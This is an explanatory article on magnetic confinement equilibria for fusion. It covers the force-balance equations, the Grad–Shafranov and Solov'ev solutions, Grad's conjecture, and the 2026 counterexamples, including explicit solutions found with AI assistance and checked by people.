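# New magnetic field solutions for fusion reactors found with AI

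## What was found, and the equations of magnetic confinement

On 7 October 2026, four researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland published exact formulas for magnetic fields that could hold a plasma in balance inside a twisted ring. A plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into ions and electrons. *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (Issan, Citrin and colleagues, 2026) gives the field and the plasma pressure at every point for two families of solutions to a pair of equations. A team of Gemini 4 AI agents proposed both families. The researchers offer the solutions mainly as a test for the computer programs that calculate such fields. The paper contains no reactor design, although the press tied the news to power plants, as Udinmwen (2026) did in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*.

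### Why a ring, and why a twist

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The most promising reaction for a power plant joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a neutron. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast. This requires temperatures up to ten times that at the centre of the sun. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, and it has to stay well away from the vessel walls.

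A magnetic field can confine a plasma because charged particles spiral around the field lines instead of moving freely across them. In Wendelstein 7-X, a large German experiment, an ion's spiral has a radius of about 2 millimetres, while the plasma measures half a metre from its centre to its edge. Particles can still move freely along the field lines, so a straight magnetic tube leaks at both ends. The obvious remedy is to bend the tube until its ends meet, which gives a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Physicists call the long way round the torus the toroidal direction and the short way round the poloidal direction.

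The bending causes a new leak. By Ampère's law, the toroidal field multiplied by the length 2πR of a circle around the central axis depends only on the total current in the coils, so the field weakens as 1/R with distance R from that axis. A spiralling particle then turns more tightly on the side of its small circle nearer the axis, where the field is stronger, and the circle no longer closes. Ions drift up and electrons down, or the reverse. The separated charges set up a vertical electric field, which pushes both ions and electrons outwards to the wall.

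*An Introduction to Stellarators* (2019) explains that the drift can be countered by making the field lines wind the short way around the ring as well as the long way. This works for much the same reason that turning a honey dipper keeps the honey from dripping off. A particle following such a line passes alternately above and below the middle of the ring. The drift always points the same way, so it carries the particle away from its starting surface on one half of the journey and back towards it on the other.

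Two kinds of machine produce the twist in different ways. A tokamak uses a large electric current that flows through the plasma the long way round. An ideal tokamak is axisymmetric, meaning that rotating it by any angle about its vertical axis leaves it unchanged. Its main coils are flat and fairly easy to build, and the symmetry keeps particle orbits close to their magnetic surfaces. Operators often drive the current with a transformer, which cannot ramp up indefinitely, so the machine cannot run steadily by that method. The current also feeds instabilities that can end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the whole plasma. Removing the current would mean giving up the symmetry, because an axisymmetric field with a twist always needs a toroidal current in the plasma.

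A stellarator gives up the symmetry instead. Its external coils have complicated shapes that twist the field without any driven current. Lyman Spitzer's first design bent the entire ring into a figure of eight. Most later stellarators have a non-planar centre line and a roughly elliptical cross-section that rotates along the ring. A stellarator can run continuously and tends to suffer less from current-driven instabilities, but its geometry is much harder to design. According to *The DESC Stellarator Code Suite Part III* (2022), a stellarator's external field has about ten times as many degrees of freedom as a tokamak's.

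### Force balance

Magnetohydrodynamics (MHD) is the theory of plasma as a single, electrically conducting fluid. In its ideal version the fluid has no electrical resistance. If the fluid is also at rest and nothing changes with time, the theory comes down to two equations for the magnetic field B and the pressure p:

(∇×B)×B = ∇p

∇·B = 0

The curl of the field, ∇×B, measures how strongly the field circulates around a point. Ampère's law equates it with the electric current density, J, in units where the magnetic constant μ₀ is 1. A magnetic field exerts a force on a current at right angles to both, and (∇×B)×B is that force per unit volume. On the right, ∇p points towards higher pressure, and its size is the rate at which the pressure rises in that direction. The plasma pushes from high pressure to low with a force −∇p per unit volume, so the first equation requires the magnetic force to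 cancel that push everywhere. The second equation means that the magnetic field has no isolated poles where a field line could start or stop. A pair (B, p) that satisfies both equations is an MHD equilibrium.

A standard identity splits the magnetic force into two parts:

(∇×B)×B = (B·∇)B − ∇(|B|²/2)

The first part is a tension along curved field lines, like that in a stretched cord. The second has the form of a pressure gradient, so |B|²/2 is the magnetic pressure. The split also shows a link to fluid dynamics. In *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, Landreman (2026) treats B as the velocity of an ideal incompressible fluid. The same two equations then describe a steady flow, so a new equilibrium is also a new exact flow.

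One consequence of force balance governs the whole geometry. Take the dot product of both sides of the first equation with B. A cross product is perpendicular to each of its factors, so the left side vanishes, and what remains is

B·∇p = 0.

This expression is the rate of change of pressure along the field, so the pressure is constant on every field line. Wherever ∇p is not zero, the points of equal pressure form a surface, and a field line that starts on the surface stays on it. The same argument with J in place of B shows that current lines also lie on these surfaces. For confinement, the surfaces should be closed and nested, with the highest pressure in the middle. They can be tori but not spheres, because a theorem of topology shows that a continuous field running along a sphere must vanish somewhere, while one running along a torus need not.

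The fluid picture averages over particles, so it misses effects that depend on each particle's speed and direction. A field can satisfy both equations exactly and still let some particles drift out.

### How field lines wind

A flux surface is a surface that magnetic field lines never leave; here it is a torus. In a good equilibrium, the flux surfaces are nested like the layers of an onion and shrink towards a single closed curve at the centre, the magnetic axis. In an axisymmetric machine, this axis is a horizontal circle. If its radius is 1 metre, a flux surface with a circular cross-section 10 centimetres in radius crosses the midplane 0.9 and 1.1 metres from the centre of the machine.

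The rotational transform, written ι, is the number of turns a field line makes the short way round for each turn it makes the long way, averaged over many turns. One way to picture it is to cut the torus with a vertical half-plane and mark the point where the line comes through on each circuit:

- If ι = 2, the line winds twice around the magnetic axis during one trip round the ring and comes back to exactly where it started. There is one mark.
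- If ι = 1/3, each circuit moves the mark by a third of a turn, to 120°, then 240°, then back to the start. The line closes after three trips the long way and one the short way.
- If ι is irrational, say (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, each circuit moves the mark by about 222.5° and no mark ever repeats. The line never closes, and in time it comes as near as one likes to every point of the surface.

The angles are even only with a suitable choice of poloidal angle, which is always possible on a flux surface. Tokamak physicists usually quote q = 1/ι instead, so a field line with ι = 1/3 has q = 3.

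A rational surface is a flux surface where ι is a ratio of whole numbers, and every field line on it closes on itself. Magnetic shear is the change in ι from one flux surface to the next. If ι rises smoothly from 0.30 on the axis to 0.40 at the edge, one surface has ι = 1/3 and another, further out, has ι = 3/8, with infinitely many rational and irrational surfaces between them. In a field with no shear, ι is the same on every surface, so if it is a rational number such as 2, all the field lines close.

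Stellarators are not axisymmetric, but most consist of N identical segments, called field periods, so rotating the device by 360°/N leaves it unchanged. The angle is 72° for five field periods and 180° for two, the number in the October solutions. *Diffusion for Fusion* (2025), on the design of stellarators with generative AI, treats the number of field periods as one of three basic attributes of a magnetic surface, along with the rotational transform and the aspect ratio, which is the ratio of the whole ring's radius to the radius of its tube.

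Beta (β) is the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure. A field of 5 tesla has a magnetic pressure of nearly 100 atmospheres, so a plasma at 5 atmospheres in that field has a beta of about 5%. Both pressures vary from place to place, so for a whole device Landreman uses the usual average, 2⟨p⟩/⟨|B|²⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the mean over the plasma volume. Beta matters because fusion output rises with plasma pressure while strong magnets cost money.

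### The axisymmetric case

In general, an equilibrium has four unknown functions, the three components of B and the pressure, each depending on three coordinates. Axisymmetry reduces these to a single function of two coordinates. The reduction uses cylindrical coordinates, where R is the distance from the vertical axis, φ is the angle around it and Z is the height.

Nothing depends on φ, so the equation ∇·B = 0 involves only the radial and vertical components of the field. One function Ψ(R, Z) then supplies both of them:

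B_R = (1/R) ∂Ψ/∂Z,  B_Z = −(1/R) ∂Ψ/∂R,  B_φ = I/R.

The third formula defines I as R times the toroidal field. With these components, ∇·B and B·∇Ψ are both zero for any Ψ, so Ψ is constant along field lines. The flux surfaces are the surfaces of constant Ψ, and 2πΨ is, up to a constant, the poloidal magnetic flux between the axis and the surface.

Next comes force balance. The pressure is constant along field lines and does not depend on φ, so it can only be a function of Ψ. There is no pressure gradient in the φ direction, which means the magnetic force in that direction has to vanish, and this happens only if I is a function of Ψ too. What remains is the force across the surfaces. Written out, it becomes the Grad–Shafranov equation:

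∂²Ψ/∂R² − (1/R) ∂Ψ/∂R + ∂²Ψ/∂Z² = −R² p′(Ψ) − I(Ψ) I′(Ψ),

where a prime means a derivative with respect to Ψ. A physicist chooses the functions p(Ψ) and I(Ψ) and the shape of the outermost surface, then solves for Ψ inside it. The equation belongs to the elliptic type, like those for electrostatic potentials or for the sag of a membrane, and mathematicians have well-developed methods for it.

For some choices of p and I the solution is a short formula. In 1968 the Soviet physicist L. S. Solov'ev published a family of solutions for the case in which p′ and II′ are both constants. The right-hand side is then just a constant plus a multiple of R², and a polynomial will do. The member of the family that matters most here is

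Ψ₀ = (R² − 1)²/4 + Z²,

with p′ = −2 and II′ = −2. Anyone can check it by hand. The second derivative in R is 3R² − 1, the next term contributes −R² + 1, and the second derivative in Z is 2. They add up to 2R² + 2, which is what the right-hand side gives. The pressure is p = p_a − 2Ψ₀, where p_a is its value on the magnetic axis, so it falls steadily outwards. Landreman takes I = √(1 − 4Ψ₀), and the field is then

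B = (2Z/R, √(1 − 4Ψ₀)/R, 1 − R²)

in the order R, φ, Z.

Ψ₀ is zero only at R = 1, Z = 0, so the magnetic axis is a horizontal circle of radius 1. Flux surfaces close to it have almost circular cross-sections. The surface Ψ₀ = 1/64, for instance, runs from R ≈ 0.866 to R ≈ 1.118 and reaches 0.125 above and below the midplane. Further out, the cross-sections stretch towards the centre of the machine and become egg-shaped, with the narrower end pointing inwards. At Ψ₀ = 0.16 the cross-section extends from R ≈ 0.447 to R ≈ 1.342, and its highest point is still directly above the magnetic axis. The last surface in the family, Ψ₀ = 1/4, touches the vertical axis and closes the hole in the ring.

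The winding of the field lines can also be calculated exactly. Setting X = (R² − 1)/2 gives Ψ₀ = X² + Z² and turns the egg-shaped sections into circles. For a point moving along a field line with velocity B, X changes at the rate 2Z and Z at the rate −2X, so the point moves uniformly around a circle in X and Z, completing each turn in time π. Meanwhile, the angle φ advances at the rate √(1 − 4Ψ₀)/R². The average of 1/R² over one poloidal turn is 1/√(1 − 4Ψ₀), so φ advances by exactly π, half a trip around the ring. Each field line therefore makes two poloidal turns per toroidal turn, giving ι = 2 on every flux surface, with no shear.

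The example is a simplified tokamak. Its toroidal current density is 2R + 2/R, which is never zero, as it must be by the general argument about twist in an axisymmetric field. If the plasma ends at the surface Ψ₀ = 1/64 and the pressure drops to zero there, the volume-averaged beta is 2/65, or about 3.1%. Later authors added more terms to Solov'ev's polynomials to fit the shapes of real tokamak plasmas.

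### Without the symmetry

All of these steps require axisymmetry. The function Ψ exists because nothing depends on φ, and without that symmetry no quantity is guaranteed to stay constant along a field line. The equations for a field line have the same form as those for a particle moving in one dimension, with φ in the role of time and Ψ in the role of energy. An axisymmetric field corresponds to forces that do not change with time, so the particle's energy is conserved. In a stellarator, the corresponding forces vary with φ, so energy is generally not conserved.

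Some field lines then wander chaotically through a volume, and heat escapes quickly along them. Others wind around secondary axes and form magnetic islands. Theorems by Kolmogorov, Arnold and Moser, known together as KAM theory, show that many surfaces survive a small enough departure from axisymmetry if their rotational transform is far enough from simple fractions. But there are gaps between the surviving surfaces, whereas the equilibria described so far have a flux surface through every point. In three dimensions, requiring nested surfaces places an extra constraint on the field, according to *The DESC Stellarator Code Suite Part III*.

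Rational surfaces cause a second difficulty, which involves the pressure. Force balance determines the current that flows across the field lines. That current alone would usually build up charge in some places and deplete it in others, so a current along the lines has to compensate. On a line that closes on itself, the surpluses and deficits must cancel over one circuit. They do so only if the pressure gradient vanishes on that surface or if the integral of dℓ/|B| once around a closed line, where dℓ is the length element, is the same for every line on the surface. The second alternative is the Hamada condition. Axisymmetric fields satisfy it automatically, because the closed lines on a given surface are rotated copies of one another. A three-dimensional field with shear has infinitely many rational surfaces, and the pressure gradient must vanish on each one where the condition fails.

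Physicists found partial substitutes for Solov'ev's formula, and Landreman lists the limitations of each. Mercier in 1964, and others after him, expanded the equations in the distance from the magnetic axis, which gives approximate solutions for thin rings. Lortz proved in 1970 that certain non-axisymmetric equilibria exist, but he gave no formula for them, and their field lines had no twist, so they could not confine a plasma. In 1996, Bruno and Laurence let the pressure change in sudden jumps, with a sheet of current at each one. In 1997, Kaiser and Salat wrote down explicit three-dimensional fields, but with a straight magnetic axis instead of a closed ring. Harold Grad, whose name is on the axisymmetric equation, had conjectured in 1967 that smooth toroidal equilibria with varying pressure do not exist, apart from special symmetric cases.

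## Grad's conjecture and its first disproof

In September 2026, three mathematicians proved that Grad's conjecture is false. In *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*, Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026) constructed smooth toroidal equilibria with varying pressure and nested flux surfaces but none of the symmetries Grad had thought necessary. However, the conjecture has had several versions since 1967, and this first disproof did not refute the strictest one.

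### What Grad conjectured

In *Toroidal Containment of a Plasma* (1967), the plasma physicist Grad wrote that he thought a torus much harder to analyse than an open-ended machine. Flux surfaces might not exist, particles might drift out, and there might be no self-consistent equilibrium. His conjecture grew out of this last doubt. Plasma theorists spent much of their effort on stability, which concerns whether a small disturbance to an equilibrium grows or dies away. Grad objected that this analysis assumes an equilibrium exists, and that a plasma may escape simply because there is none.

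In a 1967 passage that Landreman quotes, Grad called it "very unlikely" that a general class of toroidal equilibria with smooth pressure exists. He knew of symmetric exceptions, and in 1985 he reported that nobody had found any others. He also made the claim more precise, saying that apart from the symmetric cases there are "no families of solutions depending smoothly on a parameter". An asymmetric equilibrium would contradict this only if one could gradually reshape it into others.

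Neither sentence is precise enough to prove or refute. Constantin, Drivas and Ginsberg (2020), in *Flexibility and rigidity in steady fluid motion*, turned them into a mathematical statement, which most later authors have used. It concerns an MHD equilibrium in a region shaped like a torus or a cylinder, with these hypotheses:

- The field and the pressure are smooth, so they have derivatives of every order. This excludes sudden jumps in pressure and infinitely thin sheets of current.
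- No force acts apart from the magnetic force and the pressure. The same three authors had built smooth asymmetric fields with nested surfaces by adding a small extra force, so the condition matters.
- The surfaces of constant pressure are nested and fill the region. A field with uniform pressure therefore does not count.
- The magnetic field is not zero anywhere, except possibly on the magnetic axis.
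- The equilibrium is not isolated. There are others arbitrarily close to it, besides copies that differ only by a shift or a change of scale.

The conclusion is that the equilibrium has a plane of reflection, is axisymmetric, or has helical symmetry, meaning a screw motion leaves it unchanged. Grad's own list also included two-dimensional fields, which do not change along one straight direction and can be regarded as helical fields with no rotation.

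Of the symmetries the conjecture allows, only axisymmetry is useful for a fusion device. A ring of finite size cannot have helical symmetry, because the screw motion would carry it away along the screw's axis. A ring can have reflection symmetry, but this is useless for confinement. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues cite a theorem by David Perrella that reflection symmetry forces every field line to close if the pressure surfaces are nested tori. So if the conjecture were true, no stellarator could have an exact smooth equilibrium of the kind its designers assume. Stellarators could still hold plasmas, as they do in practice, but the plasma would have flat spots in its pressure profile or thin layers of current that the smooth equations cannot describe.

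The condition about isolated equilibria is the least concrete. Constantin and colleagues included it to match Grad's wording about families, and remarked that isolated equilibria may not exist. Other mathematicians have since found isolated steady flows on certain closed, curved three-dimensional spaces. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues take this as a hint that the condition is meaningful.

Some papers, such as *Admissible Invariant-Torus Foliations for Steady Euler Flows* (August 2026), state the conclusion differently and require a continuous symmetry, like rotation by any angle, so a mirror plane is not enough. On this reading, nested surfaces can only arise from the rigid motions of ordinary space. In *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group*, de Lacy and Sato (2026) recall a theorem that Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1960s about analytic flows, which a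 convergent power series describes near every point. In the magnetic version, if the pressure varies, the region splits into finitely many parts filled by nested tori or cylinders, apart from an exceptional set of zero volume. The theorem assumes no symmetry and restricts the shape of the surfaces in any equilibrium that exists, but it does not prove that one exists, so topology alone does not settle the conjecture.

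Drivas, Elgindi and Ginsberg (2025) proposed a stricter version of the conjecture in *On the existence of fibered three-dimensional perfect fluid equilibria*. They noted that Grad understood that asymmetric equilibria might exist if every field line closes. They considered the interesting claim to be about fields whose lines wind densely over almost every surface, as those of a sheared field do. Grad had written that such equilibria should be absent or exceptionally rare without a continuous symmetry. A counterexample to this version must have irrational rotational transform on almost every surface.

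### The argument from rational surfaces

The physical case for the conjecture starts with the current. Taking the cross product of B with the force-balance equation J×B = ∇p gives the part of the current that flows across the field:

J⊥ = (B×∇p)/|B|².

A current along the field, which one can write as σB, has to keep charge from building up. The total current has zero divergence, so

B·∇σ = −∇·J⊥.

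The left-hand side is the rate at which σ changes for a point moving along a field line with velocity B. On a closed line, σ must return to its starting value.

The Hamada condition follows from this requirement, and a short calculation shows how. Let τ be the time since the moving point crossed some fixed cut through the surface, so that B·∇τ = 1. The point moves at speed |B|, and one full circuit takes the time

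T = ∮ dℓ/|B|.

The current J = ∇τ×∇p balances the pressure, because a standard vector identity gives J×B = (B·∇τ)∇p − (B·∇p)∇τ, which equals ∇p. Any other current that balances the pressure differs from this one by a multiple of B, and zero divergence requires the multiple to be constant along each line. After one circuit of a line, the time τ has grown by T, and the formula gives a current that differs from the original by ∇T×∇p. The current can have only one value at each point, so this difference must be zero. Therefore, either the pressure gradient is zero on the surface, or T is the same for every line on it.

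In the axisymmetric Solov'ev field, the circuit time is 2π on every line. The exact solutions of autumn 2026 with closed lines also satisfy the condition by having the same circuit time on every line. Issan and colleagues find T = 2π/Ω for their ι = 2 family, where Ω is a constant of the solution, and in *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (2026) the time is 2π in all three families.

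In a sheared field, the problem extends to the surfaces near each rational surface. With suitable poloidal and toroidal angles θ and φ, the derivative along the field is proportional to ∂/∂φ + ι ∂/∂θ. If the right-hand side of the equation for σ contains a ripple that varies as cos(mθ − nφ), with m and n whole numbers, then solving for σ divides the size of the ripple by mι − n. For m = 3 and n = 1, the divisor is 0.02 where ι = 0.34 and 0.002 where ι = 0.334, so the current along the field is ten times as strong on the second surface. At ι = 1/3 the divisor is zero, so σ stays finite only if the ripple, which is proportional to the pressure gradient, vanishes there.

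The divisor shrinks in proportion to the distance x from the rational surface, so the current density grows as 1/x. *Structure of pressure-gradient-driven current singularity in ideal magnetohydrodynamic equilibrium* (2023) gives the total current through a strip next to the surface as the integral of dx/x. This integral diverges logarithmically, with each tenfold step closer to the surface adding the same amount of current, so the total is infinite however thin the strip is.

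Every interval, however short, contains fractions, so the rational surfaces of a sheared field are dense. If the Hamada condition fails on all of them, the pressure gradient must be zero on a dense set. A smooth pressure has a continuous gradient, and a continuous function that is zero on a dense set is zero everywhere. The pressure is therefore uniform, and the field does not confine the plasma.

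The word "suppose" marks an unproved step. *Steady plasma flows in a periodic non-symmetric domain* (2021) states the usual position, that the Hamada conditions do not hold in general for an asymmetric geometry with arbitrary profiles of pressure and rotational transform. A field picked at random will fail them, but the argument does not show that a specially shaped field must. There are infinitely many conditions, one for each rational surface, but the shape of a flux surface also has infinitely many adjustable parameters, so counting conditions and parameters cannot settle whether some shape meets them all.

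The argument is also much weaker if ι is the same on every surface. If that constant is irrational, there are no rational surfaces, though the divisors mι − n can still become very small for large m and n. If it is rational, every field line closes, and the infinitely many separate conditions reduce to the single condition that T depend only on the pressure. Stellarator designers can get some of the benefit with weak shear, which keeps ι away from fractions with small denominators, such as 1/2 or 1/3.

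There were other reasons to take Grad seriously. Unlike the Grad–Shafranov equation, which is elliptic, the three-dimensional equations are partly of a type in which information travels along field lines, as it does along rays for waves. According to Drivas and colleagues, Grad originally objected to solving B·∇τ = 1 when some field lines never close.

Related problems in fluid dynamics are rigid. François Hamel and Nikolai Nadirashvili proved that a smooth, steady, two-dimensional flow in a straight periodic channel must run parallel to the walls everywhere if the fluid is nowhere at rest. Constantin and colleagues extended the idea to certain axisymmetric pipe flows, but judged the full three-dimensional problem to be beyond existing techniques.

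### The exceptions before 2026

Before anyone disproved the conjecture, several groups got around the argument by either relaxing one of the conjecture's assumptions or keeping a symmetry that it allows.

Lortz's existence proof of 1970 relies on a mirror plane. If a field line crosses the plane at right angles in two places, the second half of its circuit is the mirror image of the first, and the line closes. Lortz started from a vacuum field (one without currents) of this kind and repeated a cycle of calculations. He computed the circuit time T for each line, set the pressure equal to a chosen function of T, calculated the current ∇τ×∇p, and solved for the magnetic field it produces. Because the pressure is a function of T, the Hamada condition holds at every stage. The cycle converges if the pressure is low enough.

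The resulting equilibria have ι = 0 and a plane of reflection, so they are consistent with the conjecture as Constantin and colleagues state it. It is also doubtful that their pressure surfaces are nested. The function T is constant in simple starting fields and poorly understood in others, so Drivas and colleagues warn that the pressure may have islands or flat regions. Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type*, say that these surfaces do not form a nested family of tori.

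Bruno and Laurence avoid the problem differently, by letting the pressure jump between nested layers and keeping it constant within each one, so the field there has no pressure gradient to balance. Their proof covers tori close to axisymmetric ones. The rotational transform on each interface between layers must be sufficiently far from simple fractions, so the rational surfaces lie inside the layers, where the pressure is constant. Enciso, Luque and Peralta-Salas (2021), in *MHD equilibria with nonconstant pressure in nondegenerate toroidal domains*, removed the restriction to nearly axisymmetric shapes. Their tori can be knotted and can have any number of current sheets. *On the non-existence of stepped-pressure equilibria far from symmetry* (2021) treats the same stepped profile as a practical model for stellarators, because the usual assumption of nested surfaces with a smooth pressure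 leads to the unbounded 1/x current.

*An Introduction to Stellarators* mentions the alternative of choosing the plasma's outer boundary so that the constraints hold. This keeps the pressure smooth, but the constraints must hold on every rational surface, and whether any boundary can achieve that is again the open question.

The most productive exception was straight geometry. In 1995 A. Salat and R. Kaiser found exact equilibria in an infinitely long cylinder. The field lines are ellipses in planes perpendicular to a straight axis, and the ellipses can change proportions and rotate along it. These equilibria are smooth, have nested pressure surfaces, and need not have rotational, helical or mirror symmetry. Constantin and colleagues word the conjecture to include regions of cylindrical topology, so these solutions already challenged that version. But a plasma physicist would object that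 an infinite straight tube is not a containment device, and the question remained open for the torus.

Evidence that such fields could not be bent into a ring appeared in the same year. *Nonexistence of magnetohydrodynamic equilibria with poloidally closed field lines* (1995) reports a computer-algebra study of toroidal fields whose lines close after one turn the short way round. It assumes the lower half of the torus mirrors the upper half, and expands the equations in powers of the distance from the magnetic axis. The number of constraints grows with each order. From the sixth order onwards, they rule out a non-circular axis, and on a circular axis they rule out any variation in the ellipses' proportions. They also rule out variation in triangularity and in finer features of the cross-section, up to the seventh Fourier mode. The study therefore practically ruled out non-axisymmetric equilibria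 of this type with up–down mirror symmetry.

Drivas and colleagues came closest to a torus in 2025. Their region is a cylinder with wobbly walls, where a particle leaving at one end re-enters at the other. They began with a flow in which every fluid particle circles the axis, and deformed the wall in a pattern that repeats m times around the axis. They then ran a version of Lortz's cycle with 1/m as the small quantity. A function that repeats m times around a closed line and averages to zero has to turn back before it gets far from zero, so its size is at most a constant times its rate of change divided by m. This makes each round of corrections smaller than the one before by a factor of order 1/m, and the cycle converges for large m.

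This removed two weaknesses of Lortz's proof. The pressure no longer has to be small, and its level surfaces are guaranteed to be nested cylinders. The solutions also come in large families, because one can choose the shape of the wall freely within the required symmetry. They still have mirror planes, and all their field lines close. Drivas and colleagues did not think the remaining symmetry was essential and wrote that it would be interesting to construct an example without it.

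An earlier paper, *Existence of true plasma equilibria in asymmetric magnetic fields* (Sorokina and Ilgisonis, 2024), presented a family of smooth solutions as the first explicit analytical counterexamples to Grad's conjecture. Landreman classes it with work that linearises the equations about an axisymmetric field, keeping only terms proportional to a small asymmetric perturbation. Linearised solutions leave an error proportional to the square of the perturbation. If that classification is right, the paper cannot settle whether an exact solution exists.

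### Bending a straight equilibrium into a ring

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues took the straight Salat–Kaiser equilibrium and bent it into a torus. One can check the straight solution in a few lines. In a plane at right angles to the axis, let a point move along a field line with velocity B. Measured along the principal axes of the ellipse, its position and the field are

x = (a r cos t, b r sin t),  B = (−a r sin t, b r cos t),

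where r labels the line and a and b fix the proportions of the ellipse. The acceleration of the point is −x, which means that (B·∇)B = −x. Adding the squares gives |x|² + |B|² = (a² + b²)r². If a² + b² = 2, the magnetic force is

(∇×B)×B = (B·∇)B − ∇(|B|²/2) = −∇(r²),

and it balances a pressure p = p_a − r², where p_a is the pressure on the axis. The field has zero divergence, because within each plane it carries points around ellipses without changing areas.

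Nothing in this calculation fixes how the ellipses in neighbouring planes relate to each other. Their orientation can vary along the axis in any smooth way. For a = b = 1 the cross-sections are circles, and the field is that of a uniform current flowing along the axis. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues chose a² = 1 + ρ and b² = 1 − ρ, with a small constant ρ, and let the long axis of the ellipse point at the angle

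α(ζ) = α₀ + δ(cos ζ + λ sin 2ζ).

Here ζ measures position along the axis, δ sets how far the ellipses rock back and forth, and λ adjusts the shape of the rocking. The pattern repeats every time ζ increases by 2π, and each repeat fills a cell of length 2πL whose two end faces match exactly.

Joining N cells end to end around a circle gives a ring of radius NL. The ring no longer satisfies force balance because its axis is curved, but each cell bends through only 360°/N, which is 45° for eight cells and about a third of a degree for a thousand. Each cell comes closer to the straight solution as N grows, so 1/N is a natural small parameter. The team wrote the equations for one cell in a frame that turns with the ring, so that the curvature ε appears in a single extra term and the straight solution is exact at ε = 0. They solved the equations for every sufficiently small ε and set ε = 1/N only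 at the end, so that a whole number of cells closes the ring.

The obvious way to solve them is Newton's method, which starts with an approximate solution, computes the remaining error, solves a linearised problem for a correction, and repeats. Here each correction has a fixed number of derivatives fewer than the error it removes, so after enough rounds there would be none left. The Nash–Moser method, which John Nash introduced in 1956 for a problem in geometry and Jürgen Moser developed in the 1960s, prevents this by smoothing at each round. Smoothing makes the correction slightly less accurate, but Newton's method roughly squares the error every time, from 0.01 to 0.0001 to 0.00000001, which is fast enough to make up for the lost accuracy. The approximations converge to a smooth, exact solution.

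The method requires showing that the linearised problem always has a solution, with bounds that do not become too large for fine ripples. Most of the proof, which is well over a hundred pages long, is devoted to this step. The equations behave differently near the magnetic axis and further out, and this change happens closer to the axis as the ripples along the ring become finer. The authors solved the equations in each region for each ripple frequency and matched the solutions where the regions meet. They treated the finitely many slow frequencies separately, by comparison with a case they could solve explicitly. The final correction to the bent Salat–Kaiser field is at most a constant divided by N.

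Their main theorem can be put as follows. Fix the length L. Then there are a threshold N₀ and an interval of values of λ between 0 and 1/2 such that, for every whole number N ≥ N₀ and every λ in the interval, a smooth equilibrium exists in a solid torus with these properties:

- The pressure surfaces are nested tori around a circular magnetic axis of radius NL.
- The magnetic field is zero on the axis and nowhere else.
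- The only rigid motions that preserve the equilibrium are the N rotations by multiples of 360°/N. Allowing motions that reverse the direction of the field adds none.
- Changing λ changes the equilibrium smoothly, and different values of λ give equilibria that no shift, rotation, reflection or rescaling can turn into one another.

Together these properties contradict the conjecture of Constantin and colleagues. The equilibria satisfy all of its hypotheses, and the last property shows that they are not isolated, but their symmetries include no reflection or continuous rotation.

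The claim about symmetry needs a separate argument because the exact solution differs from the straight one by a correction that has no formula. The authors used the second derivatives of the pressure on the magnetic axis, which determine the orientation of the innermost ellipses. Their setup ensures that the correction does not change this orientation. Any symmetry must map the axis to itself and preserve the pattern of angles α. Reflection in the horizontal plane would reverse the average tilt α₀, and the authors chose α₀ so that the reversed tilt differs from the original. The cos ζ term permits only rotations by whole cells. The sin 2ζ term changes sign when the direction around the ring is reversed, which rules out all remaining symmetries.

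The same tilt explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the negative result of 1995. That result applies only to tori whose upper and lower halves mirror each other. These ellipses lean on average to one side, so they lack this symmetry.

The three mathematicians used language models for technical details and for writing code, and they also had the whole theorem checked in Lean 4. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by formal rules. The check covers all four properties and uses no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A human reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians say it means. To make this practical, they put the statement in a separate file with every definition it needs beyond Lean's standard mathematical library, and they explain each definition, including what it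 means for a field to be tangent to the boundary.

Other specialists accepted the result quickly. Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas, who proved further counterexamples in November, called the proof "a technical tour de force". Landreman credited it with disproving the conjecture.

The new equilibrium has serious defects as a model of a fusion plasma. The field is zero on the magnetic axis, where the pressure is highest. The conjecture permits this, but a charged particle's spiral widens as the field weakens, and near the axis the field would be too weak to guide it. A stellarator also needs field lines that travel both the short way and the long way round. These lines close after a single turn the short way and never travel the long way, so the rotational transform ι is infinite.

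The argument from rational surfaces does not apply here because the field lines are closed. In the chosen coordinates, the circuit time T is 2π on every line, so the Hamada condition holds from the outset. There is no shear and no dense set of separate conditions to meet. The theorem therefore does not address the stricter version of the conjecture, in which lines must fill almost every surface, or settle whether the usual argument is sound for sheared fields.

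The proof also does not give a field that one could enter into a computer. The straight starting solution is explicit, but the correction is the limit of an infinite process, and the authors do not give a value for N₀. Their illustration uses eight cells and ellipses about 1.5 times as long as they are wide. They chose these proportions for visibility, and the proportions lie outside the range the theorem covers. Landreman's counterexamples from the same month have short formulas and a field that is not zero anywhere, and one of his two families has shear.

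## Landreman's explicit solutions of September 2026

Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, found his two families of counterexamples with the AI model GPT-6 Astra Pro and confirmed every equation by hand. Both families give the field and the pressure in terms of x, y and z, using functions no more complicated than square roots, exponentials and sines. In the first family, every field line closes and ι is 2 everywhere. In the second, ι varies from surface to surface, so it includes the rational surfaces on which Grad's argument depends.

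### Force balance as a condition on tension

The derivation starts from the split of the magnetic force into tension and magnetic pressure, (∇×B)×B = (B·∇)B − ∇(|B|²/2). The last term is already a gradient. A plasma pressure can therefore balance the whole force exactly when the tension (B·∇)B is a gradient too. Suppose that

(B·∇)B = −∇Q

for some function Q. Force balance then holds with

p = constant − H, where H = Q + |B|²/2.

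So it is enough to find a field with zero divergence whose tension is a gradient. The pressure follows at the end.

The equation for Q is Euler's equation for steady flow if B is taken as the velocity of an incompressible fluid of density 1 and Q as the fluid's pressure. The electric current then corresponds to the fluid's vorticity, and H is the Bernoulli function, which is constant along each streamline. The plasma pressure, which is different from the fluid pressure, equals a constant minus H, so it is highest where H is lowest.

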